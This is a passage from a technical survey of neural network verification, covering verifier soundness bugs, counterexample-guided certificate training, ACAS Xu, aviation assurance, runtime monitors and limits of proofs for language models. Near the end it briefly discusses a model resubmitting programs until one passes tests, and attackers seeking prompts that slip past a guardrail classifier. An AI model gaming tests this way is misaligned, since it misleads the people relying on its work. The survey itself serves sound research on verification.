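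They then tried to find counterexamples near the planted points with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, and kept only the 206 cases in which both failed. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labelled input, on a scale from −1 to 1. The benchmark therefore also shows that even a very thorough search can miss a counterexample.

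Any verifier that "proves" one of these 206 cases must contain a bug. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou each "proved" at least one. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine cases as proved when splitting on neurons. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both used. Some image networks contain layers that average the values in a small window and then move the window along. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Two verifiers that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

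No verifier returned a false result on the networks with ordinary layers and ReLUs, and PyRAT returned none on any network tested. The bugs were in less common features, as is usual with software.

The organisers added a version of SoundnessBench to the competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that year's version had a counterexample. The 2026 version also contained properties that verifiers could prove, so a developer could not assume that every property was false. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances and got the other wrong, even though its own team had designed the benchmark. The penalty for that wrong answer put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

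An AI system, Claude Code, wrote Vibecheck. Its creators call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people produce by instructing an AI system, often without reading all the code. Its record of solving so many instances without a detected error is good evidence that it works, but this evidence comes from testing and has the same limits as it would for any other program. A verifier can be right on thousands of benchmark problems and still mishandle a type of layer that none of them contains.

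A better remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Counterexamples can already be checked independently, since anyone can run the network on one. The proof would record the cases the verifier considered and the lines it used to bound each neuron. For the network with two hidden neurons, A = ReLU(s) and B = ReLU(s − 1), it would record the split at s = 0 and the upper line s/2 for B when s is positive.

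The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every value of s, that the line s/2 never falls below B, and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to repeat the difficult part, which is finding the split and the line. The checker can therefore be short enough for people to read or verify, however complicated the verifier is. The main drawback is that the proof may be very long, because branch and bound can produce an enormous number of cases.

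Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't help test the many that don't. Ladner and colleagues describe making proofs compulsory in the competition as a longer-term goal. It would then matter little whether a person or an AI system had written the verifier. Murray similarly developed his mathematical proofs with AI systems and confirmed them with Rocq, a program that checks proofs. He audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems himself, because Rocq cannot determine whether a theorem is the one its author meant. His experiments used a separate Python program, which he had not verified.

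### Whether the specification captures what people want

A correct proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof if people rely on it. One specification in the 2026 competition, for a network that detects objects in images, requires that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object with enough confidence when the image changes within the allowed limits. A network could satisfy this and still report objects that aren't there, which might make a car brake hard when there is no pedestrian.

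The whole-vehicle specifications that Seshia and colleagues suggest, such as keeping a minimum distance from other objects, are much closer to what people want, but they require a model of everything that can affect the vehicle. Seshia and colleagues warn that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. Engineers usually allow for uncertainty by modelling more behaviour than can occur, but here that would produce too many false alarms. For example, if the model lets any nearby car swerve into the vehicle at any moment, no controller can meet the minimum-distance specification.

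Seshia and colleagues proposed finding assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the vehicle can monitor while it drives. An engineer might prove that the car keeps its distance as long as the car in front never brakes harder than some limit and the road is not too slippery. If the monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the car can slow down or alert the driver. Seshia and colleagues had made this work only in simple cases. It also depends on detecting the change in time, and the monitor may not detect ice until the car is already sliding.

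In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for AI systems in general. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model can include uncertainty.

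The same year, Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about a model of the physical world is only as good as the model. His example was a machine that synthesises DNA. Proving that it never makes anything harmful would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does inside a human body, which is far beyond present biology. He also argued that a certificate supplied with a machine would not be enough, because people would have to keep inspecting the machine to make sure it still matched the one in the proof.

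Dickson is right about the DNA machine. One could probably prove something narrower, for example that the machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list of known dangers, but a new pathogen would not be on the list. His argument is weaker against the scheme as a whole, because Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly make the guarantee relative to the world model. Engineers already design bridges with imperfect models, and they allow for the error with safety margins.

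People still disagree about how many of the dangers from AI involve parts of the world that anyone can model well enough for a proof. The motion of a drone can probably be modeled that well, because engineers can write down its equations and measure how far the real drone departs from them. Nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will act on what a chatbot tells them.

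## Combining the three in small networks for control and aviation

Engineers can write down how a trolley, a robot arm or an aircraft moves, and the networks that control such machines are often small enough for a complete verifier to check. Work that combines testing, training and proof has therefore gone furthest in control and aviation. Testing finds faults quickly, training repairs them, and a proof can show that none are left. Attempting a proof while the network still has many faults wastes time.

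### Search first, then prove

Many verifiers already combine searching for counterexamples with proving that none exist. SuperSimple, the minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first runs a PGD attack and tries to bound the outputs only if the attack finds no counterexample.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, takes this approach further. Ladner and colleagues report that it first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If none is a counterexample, it calculates a loose enclosure of the outputs, then a tighter one, and finally, where possible, an exact one, which requires splitting into cases. It stops as soon as a step gives an answer or time runs out.

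Suppose a search takes *a* seconds, a proof attempt takes *b* seconds, and the search finds a counterexample for a fraction *s* of the properties. Searching first takes *a* + (1 − *s*)*b* seconds per property on average, compared with *b* for going straight to the proof, so it saves time whenever *a* is less than *sb*. If a search takes 0.1 seconds and a proof attempt takes 10, searching first saves time when the search finds counterexamples for more than 1% of the properties.

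The real saving can be larger, because verifiers tend to spend the longest on false properties. No bound can prove a false property, so the verifier tries every refinement it has before stopping. Deshmukh and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. Attacking each image first cut the average time from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds, and the attacks settled 40 per cent of the images. The proof stage then averaged 0.14 seconds over all the images. If the other 60 per cent took equally long in both set-ups, the vulnerable images had taken about 2.7 seconds each without the attack, more than eleven times as long as the rest. The project was small and some of its robustness figures are hard to believe, but the timing fits how bounding methods work.

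How often the search succeeds depends on the networks. For the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found a counterexample to each of the 662 properties that any verifier validly refuted. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hid the counterexamples from PGD, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a property holds, and searching first affects only how long the answer takes.

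### Training with a verifier in the loop

A counterexample from a verifier can also serve as a training example. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces this idea to program synthesis, where researchers call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a candidate that works on a finite set of samples. A verifier checks the candidate on the whole domain and returns a counterexample if there is one. The learner then adds the counterexample to the samples and tries again.

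Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used such a loop to build the safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark, as described in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Each certificate is a small network V that takes the state of a machine and returns a number. A number of zero or less marks the state as safe. Every state marked safe must respect the safety limit and lead only to states also marked safe.

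In an invented example of the loop, a trolley must never pass the 10-metre point on a track. Each second it moves forward by its current speed, and the controller then lowers the speed by 1 metre per second until the trolley stops. Starting at 5 metres with a speed of 3, it reaches 8 metres at speed 2, then 10 metres at speed 1, and stops at 11 metres. The first three states are within the limit, but they are unsafe because the trolley can no longer stop in time.

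1. *Train.* The developer fits V on random states. The value of a state should be the larger of two numbers, its own violation of the limit and the value of the state that follows. The result is only approximate. Suppose it wrongly marks the states at 5, 8 and 10 metres as safe, but not the one at 11.
2. *Attack.* A gradient search looks for marked states that break either requirement. It finds the state at 10 metres, which leads to an unmarked state.
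3. *Retrain.* The program saves this counterexample and adjusts the weights until V no longer marks it. But now the state at 8 metres leads to an unmarked state, so it has become a counterexample too. After the next round the same happens to the state at 5 metres. Attack and retraining therefore alternate many times.
4. *Verify.* Once the search has found nothing for a set number of rounds, a complete verifier looks for a counterexample in the whole state space. If none exists, the certificate is finished.
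5. *Add the counterexample and go back.* If the verifier finds one, it joins the saved examples and the program returns to step 2.

A freshly trained certificate usually has many counterexamples, and each call to the verifier returns only one, whereas the gradient search tests 1,000 states at a time. Going straight from step 1 to step 4 would therefore work in principle but would usually take many calls to the verifier.

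The counterexamples lie close to the edge of the marked region, where the steepest direction points straight out of the region. Ordinary PGD therefore takes smaller and smaller steps and gets stuck, so Yang and colleagues change the search direction to let it move along the edge.

The loop ended with a proof on all nine tasks, running on an ordinary eight-core processor. The table shows four of them, and its last column gives the share of truly safe states, as estimated from simulated runs, that the finished certificate marks as safe.

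| Task | Numbers in the state | Calls to the verifier | Time for steps 2 to 5 | Safe states marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (much like the trolley) | 2 | 1 | 29 seconds | 94% |
| Keeping a car in its lane | 4 | 4 | 186 seconds | 75% |
| Robot dog avoiding an obstacle | 5 | 2 | 646 seconds | 87% |
| Robot arm avoiding a wall | 6 | 15 | 859 seconds | 40% |

The first call to the verifier succeeded on five of the nine tasks, so the gradient search had already led to the removal of every fault in those cases. On the robot arm, there were fourteen occasions when the verifier found a counterexample after the search had stopped finding any. A developer without a verifier would have stopped at the first of these occasions with a faulty certificate.

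Other researchers had used an unverified certificate on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that their version of this certificate marked as safe, even though the dog went on to break the limit. The certificate from the loop did not mark that state as safe.

The figure for the robot arm is low because retraining tends to shrink the marked region, since the easiest way to remove a counterexample is to mark fewer states. In the extreme case, the network marks no states. The resulting certificate is useless, but it meets both requirements because there is no marked state that could violate them.

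To counter this, Yang and colleagues also train the network to extend the region to states just outside it that lead into it. A trolley at 3 metres with a speed of 3 is within the limit and moves to 6 metres at speed 2. If the second state is safe, so is the first, and the certificate can mark both.

### When the loop does not end

The method succeeded on nine tasks, but Yang and colleagues list several ways it could fail on others. The search may keep finding counterexamples because the network forgets old ones as it learns new ones. The search may also find no counterexamples when the verifier always finds one. Verification may take too long, as it did for one fairly small network with only four inputs, which took more than two hours until they changed the initial training so that fewer neurons switch on or off between neighbouring states. Finally, the marked region may shrink to nothing.

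*Fossil 2.0* (2023), a tool that builds several kinds of certificate with the same kind of loop, runs until it finds a proof or reaches a time limit. If it reaches the time limit, the machine may have no useful certificate, or the loop may have failed to find one that exists.

Researchers have tried to make each round more productive. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains the controller and the certificate together. For each counterexample, it adds several nearby points to the training data, in the hope that the network will learn the right behaviour around the counterexample and not just at that point. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains on whole regions of unsafe states. It reports that this method converged faster on every benchmark tested and produced certificates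 for complex tasks on which single-point counterexamples had failed.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, warns that training on counterexamples also does nothing to make the final network easy to verify and typically needs specially designed starting weights. It describes certified training as an alternative. The training data are boxes that together cover the state space, the loss is the verifier's bound on each box, and the program splits boxes into smaller ones during training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) checks the properties on whole sets during training, which removes the separate verification phase.

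Whichever method produced the network, the proof has to cover the final weights, because a training step that repairs one fault can create another elsewhere. Rerunning the saved counterexamples is a good quick test after each change, since a computer can check thousands of them almost instantly, but passing shows only that the known faults have not come back. The proof also has to be repeated if anything changes after the loop has ended, such as when the network is trained on new data, its weights are stored with fewer digits, or the controller is replaced. Repeating it would be no burden on the robot arm, where the final proof took 5.5 of the 859 seconds, but on the robot dog it took 312 of the 646 seconds.

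### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known case in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance how good each of five advisories would be in a huge grid of possible encounters. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables of scores take up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained prototype networks to imitate them in less than three megabytes.

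There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each output is a score for one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

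A developer can compare the networks with every entry in the tables, but real encounters fall between the grid points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties that should hold throughout regions of inputs. The third property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more.

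In 2017 Reluplex proved this property on all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tried it, and proved five of the other properties in full. The remaining results were mixed:

- Property 1 puts an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks and ran out of time on four.
- Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in the same situation. Reluplex proved it on one network and reported counterexamples on 35.
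- Property 7 concerns strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex ran out of time.
- Property 8 concerns the advisory that may follow a weak left turn. Reluplex refuted it.

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about four and a half days of computation. In 2026 the verifier PyRAT proved property 1 on all 45 networks in less than three seconds each. Some of this speed-up of several thousand times in nine years comes from faster computers, but most of it must come from better methods. The competition now runs 186 checks, covering properties 1 to 4 on every network and the other six on one network each. The verifiers that settled all 186 proved the property in 139 of them and found counterexamples in the other 47, including the check of property 7.

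Reluplex reported a proof of property 2 on one of 36 networks and counterexamples on the other 35. In 2026, several verifiers proved the property on two of those 36 networks, so one of Reluplex's counterexamples was probably spurious, most likely because of rounding.

Proofs of this kind concern a single advisory at a single moment. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. A network that warned the pilot only then would satisfy the property, but the warning would come too late to help. Finding out whether the networks prevent collisions requires following both aircraft through a whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the situation that determines the next.

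In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran started from collisions and worked backwards to the situations that could have led to them. They rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to a network, so the network could receive only a finite number of inputs, and they could run it on each one to find the advisory. If no backward path had reached a permitted starting position, the rounded system would have been safe.

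Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory at once, and the other aircraft flew straight. The proof failed even under these favourable assumptions. As they made the grid finer, they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also let the aircraft collide. So networks that satisfy most of their individual properties can still fail to prevent collisions. The result applies to the early prototype networks, and doesn't show that the tables they imitate are unsafe.

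### How aviation bodies divide the work

Aviation rules have long required developers of ordinary software to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Since 2011 a supplement to these rules, DO-333, has also let them use proofs in place of some tests. Tracing doesn't work for a network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore been developing an additional process called learning assurance.

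The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks the developer to define the system's operating conditions and show that the data represent them. The developer then measures performance on separate test data and checks that the trained model is stable and robust. After converting the model into the form that will run on the aircraft, the developer has to verify it again, because the converted program may differ from the network covered by a proof.

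In April 2023 EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, on where proofs could supply some of this evidence. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken over time. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could use them to monitor a component's condition in flight.

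Collins has also submitted three versions of this estimator to the verification competition, with 400 to 800 inputs each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the specifications are of three types:

- *Robustness.* The estimate must stay within limits when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent.
- *Monotonicity.* When certain readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent in one direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
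- *If-then.* When the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range too.

In 2026 seven verifiers settled all 62 checks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples that showed real violations, so verification is already practical for this network. But the robustness and monotonicity checks cover only the regions around points drawn at random from the test data, so they have the same sampling limits as certified accuracy. Only the if-then properties cover regions that an engineer chose.

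None of the 62 checks shows that the estimates are accurate. Nobody has a formula for the true remaining life of a bearing, so engineers have to train the network on some recorded failures and test its accuracy on others. Proof can then rule out some absurd behaviour, such as predicting a longer life for a more worn part. This combination seems sensible for a maintenance aid. A system whose failure could destroy the aircraft would need evidence of failure rates far too low to measure by testing, and no collection of local proofs provides that evidence.

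The rules are unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, have worked jointly on a process standard for aeronautical products that use machine learning. The standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still a draft at the start of 2025. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory material on trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law, so a developer who relies on it still has to agree with the regulator on what evidence will be enough.

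### Monitors with a simpler fallback

Some controllers are too large to verify, or fail verification in a few situations in ways that training can't fix. An engineer can still use such a controller by pairing it with a monitor and a simpler fallback. The monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out, and the fallback takes over when the check fails. The engineer then needs to verify only the monitor and the fallback.

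A verified certificate makes a good monitor. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the program predicts the state that would follow the main controller's next action. If the certificate marks that state as safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program uses the action of a backup controller for which it has proved the certificate. The backup action is safe because the machine is already in a marked state, and from there the backup controller leads only to marked states.

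Suppose the trolley now has a fast but unverified main controller, with the braking controller as its backup. At 2 metres and a speed of 2, the main controller commands a speed increase of 1. That would put the trolley at 4 metres with a speed of 3. It could then stop in 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, right at the 10-metre limit, so the monitor allows the command. The main controller next commands a constant speed, which would put the trolley at 7 metres with a speed of 3, and it could not stop before 13 metres. The monitor rejects this command and switches to the braking controller. The trolley then reaches 7 metres at a speed of 2 and can still stop at 10 metres.

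The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so it still holds if the controller is a network with a billion weights or has just been retrained. Only a change to the certificate, the backup or the model of the trolley's motion would require a new proof.

A safety certificate that is too cautious reduces performance. The robot arm's certificate marks only 40 per cent of the safe states, so a monitor based on it would often override good actions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* reports a real driving experiment in which the vehicle avoided obstacles and drove normally between interventions. This is encouraging, but one experiment provides little evidence about rare failures.

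The proof also depends on the model of the machine. Yang and colleagues approximated nonlinear motion with a small network, and their proofs hold for that approximation. Errors in the model can be serious. If wet rails halve the trolley's braking, the state the monitor allowed, 4 metres at speed 3, leads to a stop at 14.5 metres. The engineer can allow for such errors by requiring a margin. Switching controllers doesn't help if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

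The fallback must also suit the machine. A trolley can stop, and an airline can ignore a doubtful estimate of a part's remaining life and replace the part on the usual schedule, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. For ACAS Xu, the original tables are an obvious fallback, but the networks were introduced to save memory, and carrying the full tables would cancel that saving.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses both the networks and the tables in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). A verifier checks, region by region, whether the networks' advisories are consistent with the tables. The aircraft uses the networks where the check succeeds and carries table entries only for the remaining regions. Better training or a better verifier leaves fewer of these regions, which makes the onboard table smaller.

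## Combining the three for language models and agents

A trolley's controller takes a few numbers and returns one, and an engineer can write its safety limit as an inequality. A language model takes whatever text a user types and can return thousands of words. People want it to be truthful and to give no dangerous help, but neither requirement has an agreed formal statement. Developers therefore get most of their evidence from training and testing. Proofs so far cover small models, small parts of a system, or single outputs.

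### Why text is hard to specify

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model has to try every prompt in the worst case. To do better, it needs an input set with structure that a proof can use.

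For images, the box around a photograph provides that structure. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that text has no equally convenient neighbourhoods, because tokens are discrete. Small changes also matter more in text. If a user asks which medicines she can take together, changing "can" to "can't" reverses the right answer. Huang and colleagues got around this by using lists of synonyms, which works reasonably well when the output is only a positive or negative label.

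A chatbot chooses its output one token at a time, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that changing one token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. A specification that required the same reply to every rewording of a question would be too strict, since two good answers can share few words, but one that required only the same meaning would have to define when two replies mean the same thing.

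"Gives no dangerous help" is even harder to define. A paragraph on how a toxin affects the body may help a doctor or a poisoner, and several answers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A developer can write detailed rules and use a second model to classify whether a reply breaks them. That makes the requirement measurable, but a proof would then show only that the second model classifies the replies as acceptable.

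### How far proofs about transformers reach

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose characteristic operation is attention. For each token, an attention head calculates a list of numbers called a query, q, and compares it with a key, kⱼ, for every token j it can read. The comparison gives a score sⱼ, which is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by a constant. The head turns the K scores into weights that add up to 1,

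aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)),

and returns a₁v₁ + … + a_Kv_K, where vⱼ is a third list of numbers, the value of token j. The step from scores to weights is called softmax. A verifier for ReLU networks deals with bent lines, but here it has to bound products and quotients of quantities that all vary together.

Suppose a head reads three tokens with values 0, 2 and 4, and each e^(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 3. Each weight then lies between 1/7 and 3/5. If a verifier bounds the weights separately, it gives the second and third tokens their minimum weight of 1/7 and computes a lower bound of 6/7, or about 0.86, on the output. But the weights must add up to 1, so the first token would need a weight of 5/7, which is above its maximum of 3/5.

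In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) calculate the exact minimum for such intervals. They prove that it always occurs when every score is at one end of its range, with the lowest-value tokens at the high end and the rest at the low end. After sorting the tokens by value, the program only has to try K + 1 cases. The example has four cases, with outputs of 2, 1.2, 1.43 and 2, so the true minimum is 1.2.

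The improvement can be large on small models. One test model cuts an image of a handwritten digit into 16 patches and classifies it as a zero or a one. At ε = 0.03, the exact calculation raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. With all ten digits and a smaller ε of 0.02, the share rose from 3.3 to only 12.9 per cent.

They also prove that no verifier can get a better bound from the score intervals alone. A tighter bound requires information that the intervals leave out, such as how the scores vary with each other or with the values. For example, if q is a single number between −1 and 1 and the keys are 2 and 1, the scores are 2q and q. Separate intervals allow the first score to be 3 lower than the second, but the scores never differ by more than 1.

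*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that attention is hard to verify because it multiplies queries by keys. Finding the worst output of a single head is NP-hard when the query and the keys vary over boxes, even with two tokens. The problem becomes easy if the query is fixed, or if the input set is a list of permitted token substitutions. On all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, Ataei's new bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. They do not yet bound what GPT-2 writes, because the heads' outputs still have to pass through the rest of the network.

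Verifiers for complete transformers have mostly worked on very small ones. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 competition cases undecided on vision transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report those results for a perturbation radius of only 1/255.

Work on text often uses zonotopes instead of boxes, according to the overview in *NLP Verification* (2024). A zonotope is a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Two quantities can share a coefficient, so the verifier tracks how they vary together. If x = 3 + 2a and y = 1 + 2a, then x − y is exactly 2, whereas separate intervals for x and y would only show that it lies between −2 and 6. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes for language models because a computer can pass them through linear layers efficiently.

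### What the GPT-2 certificates prove

The most ambitious results come from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked with the complete 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and tried to certify that its most probable next token stays the same when every number that represents the prompt changes by up to ε. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate how the scores of the 20 most probable tokens respond to small changes in each input number.
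2. Treat the network as linear around the prompt, which gives a zonotope for those scores.
3. Add an allowance for the error in this approximation.
4. Limit how far the last hidden layer can move, to rule out the other 50,237 tokens.

The table gives the results for 50 prompts at each radius.

| ε | Certified | Unchanged under every attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
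| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

These input sets contain no text other than the original. According to Zhang and colleagues, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. The certificates therefore cover tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text, but do not cover replacing even one word with a misspelling or synonym.

The certificates are also not strict proofs. Zhang and colleagues estimate the limit in step 4 from 20 sampled disturbances and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed the next token for two inputs that the method had certified. They raised the factor to 2, and the attacks found no further false certificates. This makes the certificates more credible, but a stronger attack might require a factor of 3. There is a formula that gives a guaranteed bound on the error of the linear approximation in step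 3. On a small four-layer transformer, it gave an allowance at least 75 times larger than the sampled one, so few of the GPT-2 certificates would probably remain valid under it.

Another of their results, on GPT-2's first layer, is more worrying. They tried to certify that a head keeps at least a fifth of its attention on the token it originally attended to most. At ε = 0.001 the method certified 95.4 per cent of cases, but attacks had broken the property in 11 per cent of all cases. At ε = 0.005 it certified 85.4 per cent, but only 44.8 per cent had survived the attacks. A sound method cannot certify more cases than survive an attack. Unless the two figures measure different things, many of these certificates are false, although the paper presents the higher figures as an advantage.

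A certificate for the next token also covers very little of a reply. If the program always chooses the most probable token, a 100-token reply needs 100 certificates. If each succeeded 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 100 would succeed for about one reply in 4,000. The true share is probably higher, because some prompts are easier throughout. However, this calculation applies only to programs that always choose the most probable token, and most chatbots choose partly at random.

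*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) deals with this randomness one prompt at a time. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a tree of likely replies. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90 per cent, or their number reaches a set maximum. It then calculates exactly how likely the tree is to produce, for example, biased text.

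The calculation is exact only for the replies in the tree. Google's Gemma model needs three tokens on average to cover 90 per cent of the probability at each step. With three tokens per step, a tree of ten-token replies has 59,049 branches and covers about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the probability. At 50 tokens, it would cover half a per cent and have far too many branches to build. Even if no branch is biased, the model may produce biased text outside the tree. Finding bad replies in the tree is more informative, because their total probability is a lower limit on the model's probability of giving a bad reply, as in the search by Nazeri and colleagues.

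Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states, for which verification algorithms already exist. Their construction approximates a transformer with one attention layer on texts up to a chosen length, and needs a table with a row for every such text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, texts of up to two tokens would require 2.5 billion rows, so the idea is far from practical.

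### Verifying a small component

A developer who can't verify the whole model may be able to verify a part that matters. For example, lawmakers have proposed requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when a user asks. A chatbot could meet this requirement by using a small classifier to recognise the question and sending a fixed answer whenever the classifier detects it. The developer would then need to verify only the classifier.

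This is the idea behind safeNLP, the competition's benchmark of sentence classifiers. A large language model turns a sentence and its variants into lists of numbers, and each input set is a box around those lists. The verifiers check only the small classifier that takes these lists as input. In 2026 they settled all 1,080 checks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

Neither result applies directly to sentences. The box contains many lists that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never occur in use. A user may also word the question in a way that makes the large model produce a list outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Testing can measure how often this happens with new wordings. The large model remains unverified, because the proof covers only the classifier it feeds.

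The same approach could help with guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's prompts and replies for harmful content. *Beyond Red-Teaming* fits a statistical distribution to the classifier's internal values for harmful prompts, and derives certificates for that distribution instead of for individual texts. Such a certificate depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the harmful prompts people will send, and attackers have an incentive to look for prompts outside it.

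### Certifying behaviour over a described set of prompts

Sampling requires much less of the model, because the tester only has to run it. The difficulty is specifying exactly what she is sampling from, which in ordinary benchmarks is often just a file of prompts that somebody collected. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language in which a tester writes down the distribution itself.

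One Lumos example tests conversations in which a user keeps asking for harmful information. The tester lists the questions and links those with related meanings. The program starts at a random question, follows random links to others, and asks the model each one in turn. Another program judges the replies. After enough conversations, Lumos calculates Clopper–Pearson confidence limits on the probability of a harmful conversation.

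A short description can cover many conversations. For example, 1,000 questions with ten links from each allow up to 10 million conversations of five questions. If the tester samples 100 and none turns harmful, the probability of a harmful conversation is at most 3.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies to the average across all the conversations, so a particular one may still turn harmful every time.

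Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to describe driving scenes for Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text. In scenes with a right turn in the rain, Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90 per cent. They also tested whether Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, would reveal private email addresses and similar information. For this test, they combined sampling with a verifier called Beaver, which bounds the probability of a leak over all the replies to one prompt. Under a distribution of adversarial prompts, the probability of a leak was at least 24 per cent.

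Both results are bad enough to rule out letting that version of Qwen-VL advise a driver, even if real rainy right turns differ somewhat from the generated ones. A good result would be harder to rely on, because it would hold only for the distribution in the program. Writing the distribution down at least lets a critic see what it leaves out, such as cyclists or night driving, and add it.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantees possible for language models in real use. This seems right for the overall behaviour of a large model whose weights are secret, but it is too pessimistic for tasks where someone can check each answer.

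### Checking the output instead of the model

Suppose a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language. A proof checker such as Rocq, which Murray used for his certifier, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The check doesn't depend on how the model works or whether it is reliable. A model that is wrong 99 times in 100 is still useful if the checker rejects all 99 failures, and the developer can retrain the model without verifying anything again.

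Code can work the same way. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists. The specification is that, for every list, the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. The model writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification, much as Dijkstra recommended for human programmers. Once the checker accepts the proof, the program is correct for every list, including those nobody would have thought to test.

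Tests are a riskier check than a proof checker, because a model can keep submitting programs until one passes. If each wrong program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the tests, a model that submits 1,000 wrong programs has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. A sound proof checker accepts no wrong programs, however many the model submits.

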